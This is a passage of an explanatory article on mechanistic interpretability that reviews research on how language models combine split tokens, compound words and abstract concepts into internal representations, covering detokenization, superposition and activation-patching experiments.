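# How language models represent compound words and abstract concepts, compared with words split into several tokens

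## What is being asked, and what are tokens, neurons and features?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A long or rare word is often split into several tokens, and "machine learning", which names one thing, normally takes up at least two. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, ask whether the model combines these tokens into one internal unit for the whole word or phrase. They also ask whether it has the same kind of unit for ideas that people can express in many ways. The answer depends largely on what counts as a unit, which in turn depends on how a model processes text.

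### How a model reads "machine learning"

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. Before merging, the tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation, and no merge can cross a split. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) point out in *Faster Superword Tokenization* that this restricts tokens to full words at most. "Blackboard" can therefore be one token if it is common enough, but "social security" needs at least two, however common it is.

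The restriction is only a convention. *SuperBPE* (2025) drops it and allows "superword" tokens that span spaces, on the grounds that phrases such as "search engine" or "a lot of" work as single units of meaning and that English speakers store thousands of them in memory. A frequent phrase can then have its own vocabulary entry, so the model doesn't have to assemble it. With an ordinary tokenizer, any unit for the phrase has to be formed in the model's layers.

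Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019), and keeps one vector at every token position. Each layer uses attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) to add to these vectors, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026). Attention carries information between positions. For example, it can add to the vector at "learning" the information that the previous token was "machine". The MLP works on each position's vector separately, and it contains the neurons.

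A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It has a list of input weights, w_in, and a list of output weights, w_out. It multiplies the residual stream vector r by the input weights entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product w_in · r. It then passes that number through a fixed curve, the activation function, and adds the resulting multiple of w_out back to the stream:

output = Act(w_in · r) × w_out

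The curve in a neuron's activation function is important for detecting phrases. Suppose attention has written a 1 at the position of "learning" to mark that the previous token was "machine", and the token itself supplies another 1 to mark that the current token is "learning". A neuron that adds these two numbers, subtracts 1.5 and turns any negative result into zero will output 0.5 on "machine learning" and 0 on "machine gun" or "deep learning". A purely linear step couldn't do this, because its response to the pair is always the sum of its responses to the parts. Detecting a phrase as distinct from its words takes something like a logical AND, and MLP neurons are an obvious place to look for one.

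In models that generate text, attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. Everything the model computes at "machine", in every layer, would therefore be the same if the next word were "gun" or "shop" instead of "learning". In an article about AI, the model may already give "learning" a high probability at that point, but predicting a phrase differs from representing one that has appeared in the text. The model can form a unit for "machine learning" only at the second word or later. Similarly, when a word is split into several tokens, the whole word is first available at its last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that twelve models combine the pieces there.

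### Features, and why they need not be neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, gives examples such as "this token is a verb". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space in which every possible activation vector is a point. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) writes the assumption as a sum:

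h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + b

Here h is the vector at one position, each f is the direction of one feature, each α measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. In this decomposition, "machine learning" would be a feature with its own direction f, and its α would be about zero at almost every position but large at the second word of the phrase. The dot product of h with f estimates α.

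Researchers don't yet know how far the assumption holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weaker one, that a direction can represent a concept effectively. The weaker version has decent support. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, detect many properties, and adding a direction to the activations often shifts the output as expected. The review calls the hypothesis a useful approximation. Researchers also use the word "feature" in several senses, for directions, for nodes in a circuit, and for entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a later tool for finding directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

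Neurons are directions too. The activations of an MLP layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, so each neuron is an axis of that space. The activation function usually works on each coordinate separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with the axes during training. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so a feature there can point in any direction. It therefore makes sense to look for a "machine learning" neuron only in the MLPs, and even there features may not align with single neurons. Suppose "machine learning" raises the activations of neurons A and B by the same amount, while "social security" raises A and lowers B by that amount. The two features are at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other, yet each neuron responds to both phrases. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

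A second reason for polysemantic neurons, which has received far more attention, is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Nanda points out that GPT-2 Small must be using this, since it distinguishes some 50,000 tokens in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction is nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to it.

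Sharing causes little interference when features are rare. If two independent features each occur at a fraction p of positions, exactly one is present at about 2p of positions and both are present at only p². If p is one in a thousand, exactly one is present at about one position in 500, and both at one in a million. When only one is present, the model can often remove the interference by rounding small readings down to zero. The harder case, with both present, almost never occurs. Phrases such as "machine learning" are absent from nearly every position in ordinary text, so they are very good candidates for sharing.

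Nanda separates two forms of superposition. In the residual stream, the model compresses features it already has. In the MLPs, it may compute more new features than there are neurons, which is more puzzling because the activation function makes interference worse. If the model has to compute the meaning of "social security" from two tokens, the first appearance of that meaning is an example of the second form. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this happens in real models. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a sense of the possible scale by decomposing one layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features.

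### Where the question comes from

The idea that a model might have a neuron for a phrase gained currency through an earlier Anthropic paper. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted more neurons that a person could make sense of, and they changed the network to get them. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest numbers. Large activations then suppress small ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. One that spreads evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Features on single neurons thus have an advantage.

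To test whether the change had worked, some of the authors judged neurons from ordinary and modified models without knowing which was which. For each neuron, a judge looked at text snippets, typically 20 of them and each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired heavily. Shades of red showed how strongly it fired. The judge had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The judges rated 60 neurons from each model at each of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters).

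In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible rule for about 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models and about 60% in the modified ones. At 64 layers the gap narrowed to 33% against 42%, and the authors did not know why. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. The ratings also varied among the three judges. One was less willing to overlook weak firings and passed only about 20% of the neurons in the ordinary models, while the other two passed about 40%.

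The paper became a starting point for the study of phrases because of its less formal part, in which the authors browsed neurons in modified models with 16 or more layers. Many neurons in the early layers responded to multi-token words or compound words. One fired on the final "ing" of "Trend|ing", where the bar marks a token boundary. Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English verb. The authors called this early-layer processing "de-tokenization". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to them, and later researchers used it to name a hypothesis about the first stage of a model's processing.

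Neurons in the middle layers seemed more abstract. Elhage and colleagues' main example fired on a number, whether a numeral or a word, if and only if it counted people. In the late layers, they found the reverse of the early pattern. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", to help write "st|rag|glers", and another helped to spell "n|app|ies". They suggested a rough layout in which early layers map tokens to fairly concrete concepts, such as phrases like "machine learning". Middle layers represent more abstract concepts, such as "any clause that describes music", and late layers convert concepts back into tokens.

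This is weaker evidence for a "machine learning" neuron than its later fame suggests. The authors called the layout very preliminary. It came from networks they had altered to encourage this kind of neuron, and they had made almost no progress with the early layers of ordinary models despite considerable effort. The judging method is also limited, because snippets on which a neuron fires strongly reveal little about the many texts on which it fires weakly, and they leave out cases where the phrase occurs and the neuron doesn't fire. After publication, the authors added that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing at full strength may respond more weakly to other things.

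The researchers had seen a hint of this. The new activation function alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, so they had added a rescaling step after it to recover the lost performance. One researcher then sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The researchers suspected that features spread over many neurons were surviving as small values, which the rescaling then amplified. If so, even these networks had easily interpreted neurons for only some features, while the others remained hidden.

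Nanda, a co-author of the paper, soon turned observations like these into exercises for newcomers in a series of posts titled *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Several address the present question directly. One is to find more detokenization neurons. Another uses the name "Claire", which is a single token after a space but may be split into "Cl|aire" without one, and is to check whether the model builds a direction for the split version that resembles the whole token's. A third is to find the longest run of words that a model represents as a unit. In the post on superposition, Nanda proposes taking one feature of a polysemantic neuron and finding every other neuron that helps to represent it, to see how many there are.

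In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on, chiefly because it does not discuss sparse autoencoders. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list that year, partly because many of Nanda's ideas no longer matched what some researchers saw as the frontier. The tools have changed more than the questions, and it is still worth asking whether a model represents "Cl|aire" and "Claire" in the same way.

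### Four kinds of thing to represent

The 2022 paper describes neurons that respond to "Machine learning", "Trending" and "a number that counts people", but these pose rather different problems for a model.

A multi-token word is a single written word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "northeastern" or "stragglers". The pieces may be no guide to the meaning, or may even mislead, as the "rag" in "stragglers" has nothing to do with rags. A compound word consists of two or more words that together name one thing. Its parts are meaningful, but they don't always reveal the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows "machine" and "learning" can make a fair guess at "machine learning", but someone who knows only "social" and "security" would not guess that "social security" means a system of state pensions.

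The meaning of a name is even harder to work out from its tokens. Many people are called "Michael" or "Jordan", and neither token implies basketball, so the model must have memorized the connection between that particular pair and the sport.

All of these have a fixed spelling, so a researcher can find every instance by searching for a string. An abstract concept, such as a number of people, has no fixed spelling. "Three", "40" and "a dozen" can each refer to guests or eggs, depending on the context. A detector for the two-token string "machine learning" only needs to check the current token and the one before it, but a detector for numbers of people has to use whatever in the sentence shows what is being counted.

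The word "abstract" has two common senses. In everyday use, an abstract word stands for something intangible, such as "justice" or "learning". In the interpretability literature, an abstract feature is typically one that covers many different wordings, and this is the sense that matters for how a model builds a representation. A concept can easily be abstract in one sense but not the other. "Justice" is intangible but may well be a single token, while the feature "number of people" is abstract in the interpretability sense even though people are tangible. Elhage and colleagues could therefore classify "machine learning", which is intangible, as a concrete concept.

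A "machine learning" feature might respond to that exact pair of words or to the topic. A topic feature would also respond to "ML", to a sentence about training a classifier, and to the French "apprentissage automatique". Snippets containing the phrase "machine learning" would fit both descriptions, so distinguishing them requires texts that discuss the topic without the phrase or use the phrase in an unusual context.

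### Three things "single" can mean

People who say that a model has a single representation of a phrase may have any of these in mind:

- One neuron: a unit in one MLP layer that fires on the phrase and on little else.
- One direction: a line in activation space along which the phrase stands out, whether or not it coincides with any neuron.
- One vector at one position: the whole residual stream at, say, the last token of the phrase, if it contains the meaning of the whole.

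The claim that a vector represents the phrase is by far the weakest of the three. A residual stream vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, which also encode other information, such as grammar and the general topic. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last token of a split word can often be decoded as the full word. This is evidence of where the model represents the word, but it leaves open whether the word has its own direction there, let alone its own neuron. A neuron dedicated to one phrase would also give that phrase a direction, since every neuron is an axis of its layer's activation space, but a phrase can have a direction without having its own neuron.

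Researchers shifted, though not completely, from studying neurons to studying directions once superposition became the standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits they built from plain MLP neurons were about as sparse and as faithful to the model's behaviour as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Looking for a single neuron that represents a feature is therefore still reasonable, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks the feature.

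### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the model has a dedicated feature, something inside it that represents "machine learning" and nothing else. In the strongest version of this idea, the feature is a single neuron. Switching that neuron off should then damage the model's handling of "machine learning" but barely affect its handling of "machine gun" and "deep learning".

Alternatively, the phrase may have no neuron of its own and be represented by a combination of shared neurons. Each of these neurons also fires on unrelated phrases, and only the pattern across them is specific to this one. Switching off any one neuron should then slightly impair the model's handling of many phrases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons that fire on unrelated multi-token strings, as this hypothesis requires. The hypothesis can be compatible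 with a dedicated feature, because a fixed pattern over shared neurons is itself a direction. A researcher who finds a clean "machine learning" direction and one who finds only neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases may both be describing the same model correctly.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no single representation of the whole phrase. "Machine" and "learning" are represented separately at their own positions, and later layers combine them when a prediction requires the phrase's meaning. The activations at "learning" should then look roughly like the sum of what the two words contribute separately. A sharper test is to block later layers from accessing the position of "machine". This should severely disrupt the model's processing of the phrase if those layers need both words, but have little effect if a dedicated feature or a shared pattern has already formed at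 "learning".

A model may represent different phrases in different ways. For "red car", combining the meanings of the two words when needed takes few resources and would work well, and probably nobody expects the phrase to have its own feature. Combining the parts seems much less plausible for "Michael Jordan", because the separate words reveal almost nothing about the person. "Machine learning" falls in between. Its meaning can be partly guessed from its words, but it is common enough in training text for a feature of its own to be useful.

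## How does a model rebuild a word that arrives in several tokens?

Researchers understand multi-token words better than compounds or abstract concepts, partly because they can create multi-token words at will. These words therefore make a useful baseline. "Table" is normally a single token, but a researcher can feed the model "ta" and "ble" instead and compare what it computes at "ble" with what it computes for the intact word. Nearly all the evidence from such experiments concerns the residual stream vector at the word's last token. It has some bearing on directions and very little on neurons.

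### Reading the word back from its last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations differ between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama2-7B splits into two to four tokens. They made nonwords by recombining tokens from different words, keeping each token in its usual position so that an ending such as "ing" still came last. They then tried to classify each item as a word or nonword by comparing the vector at its last token with the four nearest vectors from labelled items.

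In the first layers, the classifier did barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. This might only show that the model registers which tokens tend to occur together, so the researchers repeated the test with the second-to-last token of longer words. That token also tends to occur with its neighbours, but it comes before the word is complete. Accuracy reached only 61%. The classifier's mistakes often involved rare words. For example, it labelled "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

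To test whether a model represents which word it is reading, and not only that the string is a word, Kaplan and colleagues cut words that are normally single tokens into two to five random pieces and gave them to the model after 100 tokens of their original context. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the model's table of input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens when they enter the model. This method is a variant of the logit lens. The closest entry was the intact word in more than 80% of cases around layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. With typos such as "develpoment" instead of clean cuts, the share fell to 66%.

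Words that have no single token need another method, because the table contains no entry to compare them with. The researchers used Patchscopes, a technique that copies a vector from one run into a different prompt and has the model express its content in text. The prompt asked the model to repeat a word twice, with the copied vector in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the correct word 64% of the time, though it had never received such a vector as input during training. It repeated 77.4% of multi-token words correctly from at least one layer.

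Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for the 22.6% of words that failed the test. But the test only works if the model can use a middle-layer vector as input, and some vectors may represent a word in a form that only later layers can use. The successes are also a little ambiguous, because a vector that only listed "un", "h" and "appiness" in order might be enough for the model to spell out "unhappiness". The comparison with nonwords makes such a list less plausible as the whole explanation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models encode word forms, builds on this evidence by using the last token's vector to represent any split word.

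### What attention carries and what the MLP adds

If the whole word becomes available at its last token, attention must bring information there from the earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first much more strongly than a single-token word attends to the word before it, but in layers 3 to 17 it attended less strongly. The model seems to gather information from the first token early and then mostly stop attending to it. This fits with what Feucht and colleagues call token erasure, the loss of information about earlier tokens at the end of a word.

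Attention weights show where a position gets information from, but not whether that information matters. Busigin and Pinter tested this causally in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split words that are normally one token, so each split word had a correct answer to compare against. They measured success by canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of the split word and the vector for the intact word, both taken from layer 30 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

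Canonicity depends heavily on where the word is split. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Across all splits, the most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the top fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. A high score is therefore a fair sign that the model can use the word, but not a guarantee.

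Busigin and Pinter used this variation to separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP. They paired a split that the model handles well with one that it handles badly, choosing pairs that share a token. "Po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48) have the same second token, so the embedding at the second position is identical in both runs. Any difference in the outcome must come from the information that attention brings in from "po" or "err". "Fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) have the same first token, so almost the same information is available to attention in both runs. The difference must come from how later steps, including the MLP, combine that information with "lder" or "od".

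The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on "po|or", saved the output of one component at "or", and inserted it at the same place in a run on "err|or". If the component carries what the model needs to build "poor", the vector in layer 30 should move toward that of "poor", even though the text is still "err|or". They report the percentage of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes, where 0% means the patch has no effect and 100% means the patched run resembles "poor" as closely as the run on "po|or" does.

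In 6,409 pairs like "po|or" and "err|or", patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the model's second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. Patching anything earlier had no effect, because no information from the first token had arrived yet. The most effective MLP patch, in Layer 2, closed 28%. In 6,254 pairs like "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same attention patch closed just 1%, while patching the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The two 53% figures match by coincidence and can't be added, since they come from different sets of pairs.

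The patches also changed the model's predictions. For pairs that share the second token, patching raised agreement with the intact word's most likely continuation from 3.5% to 27.6%. For the good splits, agreement reached 60.4%. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word raised agreement to only 3.9%, so the gain depends on which vector is inserted.

Attention moves the representation only slightly towards the intact word, and the MLP then has to combine this contribution with the token already present. Three attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, together accounted for 39% of the gap, but the vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. These vectors depend on which token came first and contain no general signal that the combination has succeeded. A neuron for "machine learning" would likewise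 need attention to bring information about "machine" to the "learning" token, where the MLP could combine the two.

### The same intervention on ordinary word pairs

Attention carries information between neighbouring tokens in all text, so the 53% could reflect what early layers do with any input. Busigin and Pinter checked this with 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, where each word is a single token. They paired sequences that share the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and applied the same patch, copying the Layer 1 attention output at the second position from one run into the other.

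A pair of words has no single-token version, so canonicity is undefined for it. The researchers therefore scored both split words and word pairs by how closely the patched run's layer-30 vector at the last position matched the other run's. By this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs. Early attention contributes to processing a pair like "the cat", but it contributes about eight times as much when the two tokens form one word.

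This is the closest the experiment comes to the question about compounds, but Busigin and Pinter did not test any. "The cat" requires hardly any combination of meanings, since a cat is the same animal after "the" as after "a". A next step would be to run the same patch on "social security" and "national security", which also share their second word. A result near 50% would suggest that compounds use the same mechanism as split words, and a result near 6% would suggest that Layer 1, at least, processes them like ordinary adjacent words. The existing data are not enough to predict either result.

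The comparison has two limits. The researchers selected split words that showed a large difference between success and failure but could not do the same for word pairs, which may explain some of the contrast. The control also covers only Layer 1, so a model with a low figure there could still combine ordinary words a few layers later.

### Longer words and other models

Many words have more than two tokens. When Busigin and Pinter cut words into as many as six tokens, the number of layers the model needed grew with the number of tokens, but not in proportion. They patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and looked for the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. It was Layer 2 for two-token splits and Layer 6 for six-token splits. The third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

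This appears to happen because the middle tokens relay information from the first token to the last. These tokens are the same in both runs of a pair, so the researchers could replace their vectors in a successful run with those from a failed run and attribute any damage to the loss of information they had carried about the first token. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step to the right. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In four- and five-token words, the combined effect was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position separately, so the middle tokens can partly compensate for one another. Most of the success remained even with all the middle positions corrupted, presumably because the last token can also attend to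 the first directly.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the same process, using the Patchscopes test on fragments as well as whole words. With "L|ay|la", the test recovered "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at the last token in the fifth. The same pattern of growing prefixes appeared in several languages, including English and Gujarati. The test shows that the model can decode "Lay", but not that "Lay" is a step in building "Layla". Corrupting the middle position of three-token words does only modest damage, which suggests that much of the information about the first token can reach the last one without passing through the middle position.

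Busigin and Pinter repeated their main tests on twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In all of them attention brought in information and an MLP combined it, but the number of layers this took varied. The models fell into groups according to how they encode the position of each token:

- Six models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. They closed 80% of the gap within the first few layers.
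- Five use learned absolute positions, a separate vector for "position 1", "position 2" and so on. They took 5 to 10 layers.
- One, BLOOM-7B1, uses ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens. It was close to the rotary models on two-token words and drifted toward the other group as words got longer.

Size, depth, training data and tokenizer did not predict which group a model fell into. Busigin and Pinter propose that a model with relative positions can pick out "the token just before this one" immediately, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which token that is. They have not tested this explanation, and with only twelve models, some other shared property could be responsible. The result affects how far findings from one model apply to others. GPT-2, which interpretability researchers often study, belongs to the slow group, while most recent open models use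 rotary encoding.

Canonicity requires an intact single-token version of each word, which is a more important limit for the present question. Everything Busigin and Pinter found therefore concerns words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. The method excludes "Northeastern", technical terms and many names, which have no single-token version and are the words for which detokenization matters most. Because training text is nearly always tokenized in the same way, the usual division of such a word appears often in training, while a split like "po|or" almost never does. The same mechanism may well serve both.

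### Signs of detokenization in the weights

The experiments so far all depend on a choice of test words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, by Kamoda and colleagues, avoids this by examining the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model at all. The approach works because GPT-2's input at each position is simply the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. Leaving out scaling factors, the score that decides how much position i attends to position j in a given head is

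score = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where the matrix W and the vector b come from that head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, eᵢ W eⱼᵀ, depends only on the two tokens and measures how strongly one attracts the other's attention. Two others depend only on the positions.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated the token term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the token that attracts the most attention from "iens" is "sap", which completes "sapiens", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The researchers also compared the scores with counts of token pairs in web text, using AUROC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the layer's twelve heads, and some heads scored below 0.5. The position terms favour nearby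 tokens, so the combined weights direct attention to tokens that are both close and likely to pair with the current one.

The same head links "sap" to "iens" and "Peter" to "Jackson". Judging by its weights, it doesn't sharply distinguish the parts of a word from the parts of a name, and in both cases it links tokens that often appear next to each other. But attention only moves information between tokens, and the analysis doesn't cover the MLPs that would have to build a representation from that information. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that most tokens are complete words and need no detokenization, so the model should be able to switch off its attention to the preceding token, but they did not find where this happens.

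In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, two bigger versions of the same model, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3% of the gap by patching the residual stream after Layer 1. If the small model works the same way, the right tokens may already attend to each other in its first layer, but the information that identifies the word may not arrive until several layers later.

Researchers often describe detokenization as the first stage of a larger process. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposed four stages of inference. The first three resemble the sequence that Elhage and colleagues had suggested, from words to abstract features to output, and in the fourth the last layers sharpen the model's predictions. The evidence came largely from removing single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models usually kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy, but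 removing the first layer severely damaged their performance. Early layers also attended more to the previous five tokens than later layers did.

This evidence for the first stage is only suggestive. Removing the first layer would cripple a model whether or not that layer helped assemble words, and Lad and colleagues conclude that it acts as an extension of the embedding. They rely mainly on earlier studies for the claim that models then join the tokens of a word or a name. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that different kinds of token may be processed differently. Busigin and Pinter's experiments now provide much more direct evidence of the first stage for split words.

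### Words spelled out in single characters

Models cope surprisingly well even when every word is cut into letters, which is the hardest version of the problem. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with randomly chosen cuts and 90.8% with single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) covers 27 languages and finds that how well models cope varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

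When a question is spelled out in letters, a model might work with the letters themselves or first rebuild the words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for rebuilt words in three models. At every character position, they found the five vocabulary entries closest to the model's vector, then counted how many of the text's normal tokens appeared anywhere in these lists. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the normal tokens appeared, depending on the model and the benchmark.

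The score did not predict which models would lose the least accuracy when text arrived as characters. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B recovered 96.8% of the tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 53.8% and lost 2.3 points, and Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Either Qwen rebuilds words in a form that the comparison with vocabulary entries misses, or it relies less on the rebuilt words. Within a single family of models, stronger recovery in the early layers was associated with better performance, but Yang and colleagues could not trace the differences between families to any one part of the architecture.

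They also measured how removing the words affected accuracy. For each word, they took the direction of its entry in the model's output vocabulary and subtracted the residual stream's component along that direction, only at the positions of that word's characters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from an early layer onward, but barely changed when they started in later layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovers only about a quarter of the tokens early and most of the rest later, yet removing the early quarter caused most of the drop. The model apparently uses a word soon after building it, so removing the word later has little effect.

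Of the experiments on split words, this one tests the role of directions most closely. It shows that the direction associated with a word affects what the model does with the word's letters. But the direction comes from the vocabulary, so the test can't be applied to a word or phrase that isn't in the vocabulary.

The researchers also blocked attention among characters of the same word in the first five layers, while leaving attention to the rest of the text intact. Recovery and accuracy both fell. This agrees with the results on two-token splits that rebuilding a word depends on early attention within it.

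### Does the MLP look words up or put them together?

Researchers agree that attention gathers a word's pieces and that MLPs produce something closer to the whole word, but they disagree about how the MLPs do this. Kaplan and colleagues think that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve entries from it. On this view, a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches the gathered pieces, and its output weights contain part of the stored word. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLPs instead compose the word through a continuous transformation of their inputs, without a discrete retrieval step.

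Kaplan and colleagues compared the output of each MLP, rather than the whole residual stream, with the table of input embeddings. For words with typos, the output of at least one MLP matched the correct word 70% of the time, a few layers before the word became readable in the stream. They then deleted the matching outputs for words they had split before the suffix, such as "eat|ing". The share of these words that could be read from the stream fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

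That comparison is slightly circular, because the researchers chose which outputs to delete by their resemblance to the word and then tested whether the stream still resembled the word. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model answered 88% correctly, compared with 74% when they deleted random MLP outputs and 41% when they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name. So the MLPs write something that the model needs in order to use the word, but deleting their outputs can't show whether they retrieved it or computed it on the spot.

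Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. At 0, which removes the output, average canonicity was 0.78. It rose smoothly to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1 and fell at higher factors. They argue that discrete retrieval of a stored entry should produce a threshold or a step, and that the lack of one rules it out.

This conclusion seems too strong. The factor scales an output that the MLP has already computed. Suppose the MLP had retrieved a stored vector for "poor". Adding half of that vector to the stream would still move the stream part of the way toward "poor", and canonicity would still rise smoothly. The experiment shows that later layers respond gradually to the MLP's output, but it doesn't show where that output came from. A better test would vary the signal that attention sends into the MLP, in small steps from "err" to "po", and check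 whether the MLP's output shifts gradually or jumps.

The lookup and composition accounts may also be closer than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that a word's representation combines several vectors and the model can store and retrieve it in more than one layer. If many neurons each contribute a little to "poor" and also contribute to other words, looking the word up is much the same operation as composing it. The accounts would still differ on how specific the neurons are to particular words, but neither study examined individual neurons. The failures on rare words are consistent with both accounts, since a model would have had fewer chances both to store such words and to learn to compose them.

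The disagreement about depth is easier to resolve, because the two studies measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues see MLPs start to retrieve words around layers 3 to 4. Busigin and Pinter find that the decisive work in Llama2-7B happens at Layer 1, and that deleting any one MLP output beyond Layer 3 makes almost no difference. Their patching shows where the stream first contains enough information to determine the word, while Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with input embeddings shows where the word has taken a particular recognisable form. The model could determine the word early and then rewrite its representation over several more layers.

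The evidence on both sides is limited because it comes from words that are normally single tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on MLPs used such words because the comparison needs a vocabulary entry for the right answer. For words that are always split, there is good evidence that the last token's representation often contains the whole word and that the last token attends strongly to the earlier pieces. There is much less evidence about what the MLPs do.

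### Putting rebuilt words into the vocabulary

If the last token's vector represents the whole word, it should be usable as a new vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with Llama2-7B. For each multi-token word, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They used existing tokens to learn a mapping from that layer's vectors to entries in the input and output tables, then used the mapping to convert the new vector. Finally, they refined the new entries in a short training run, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

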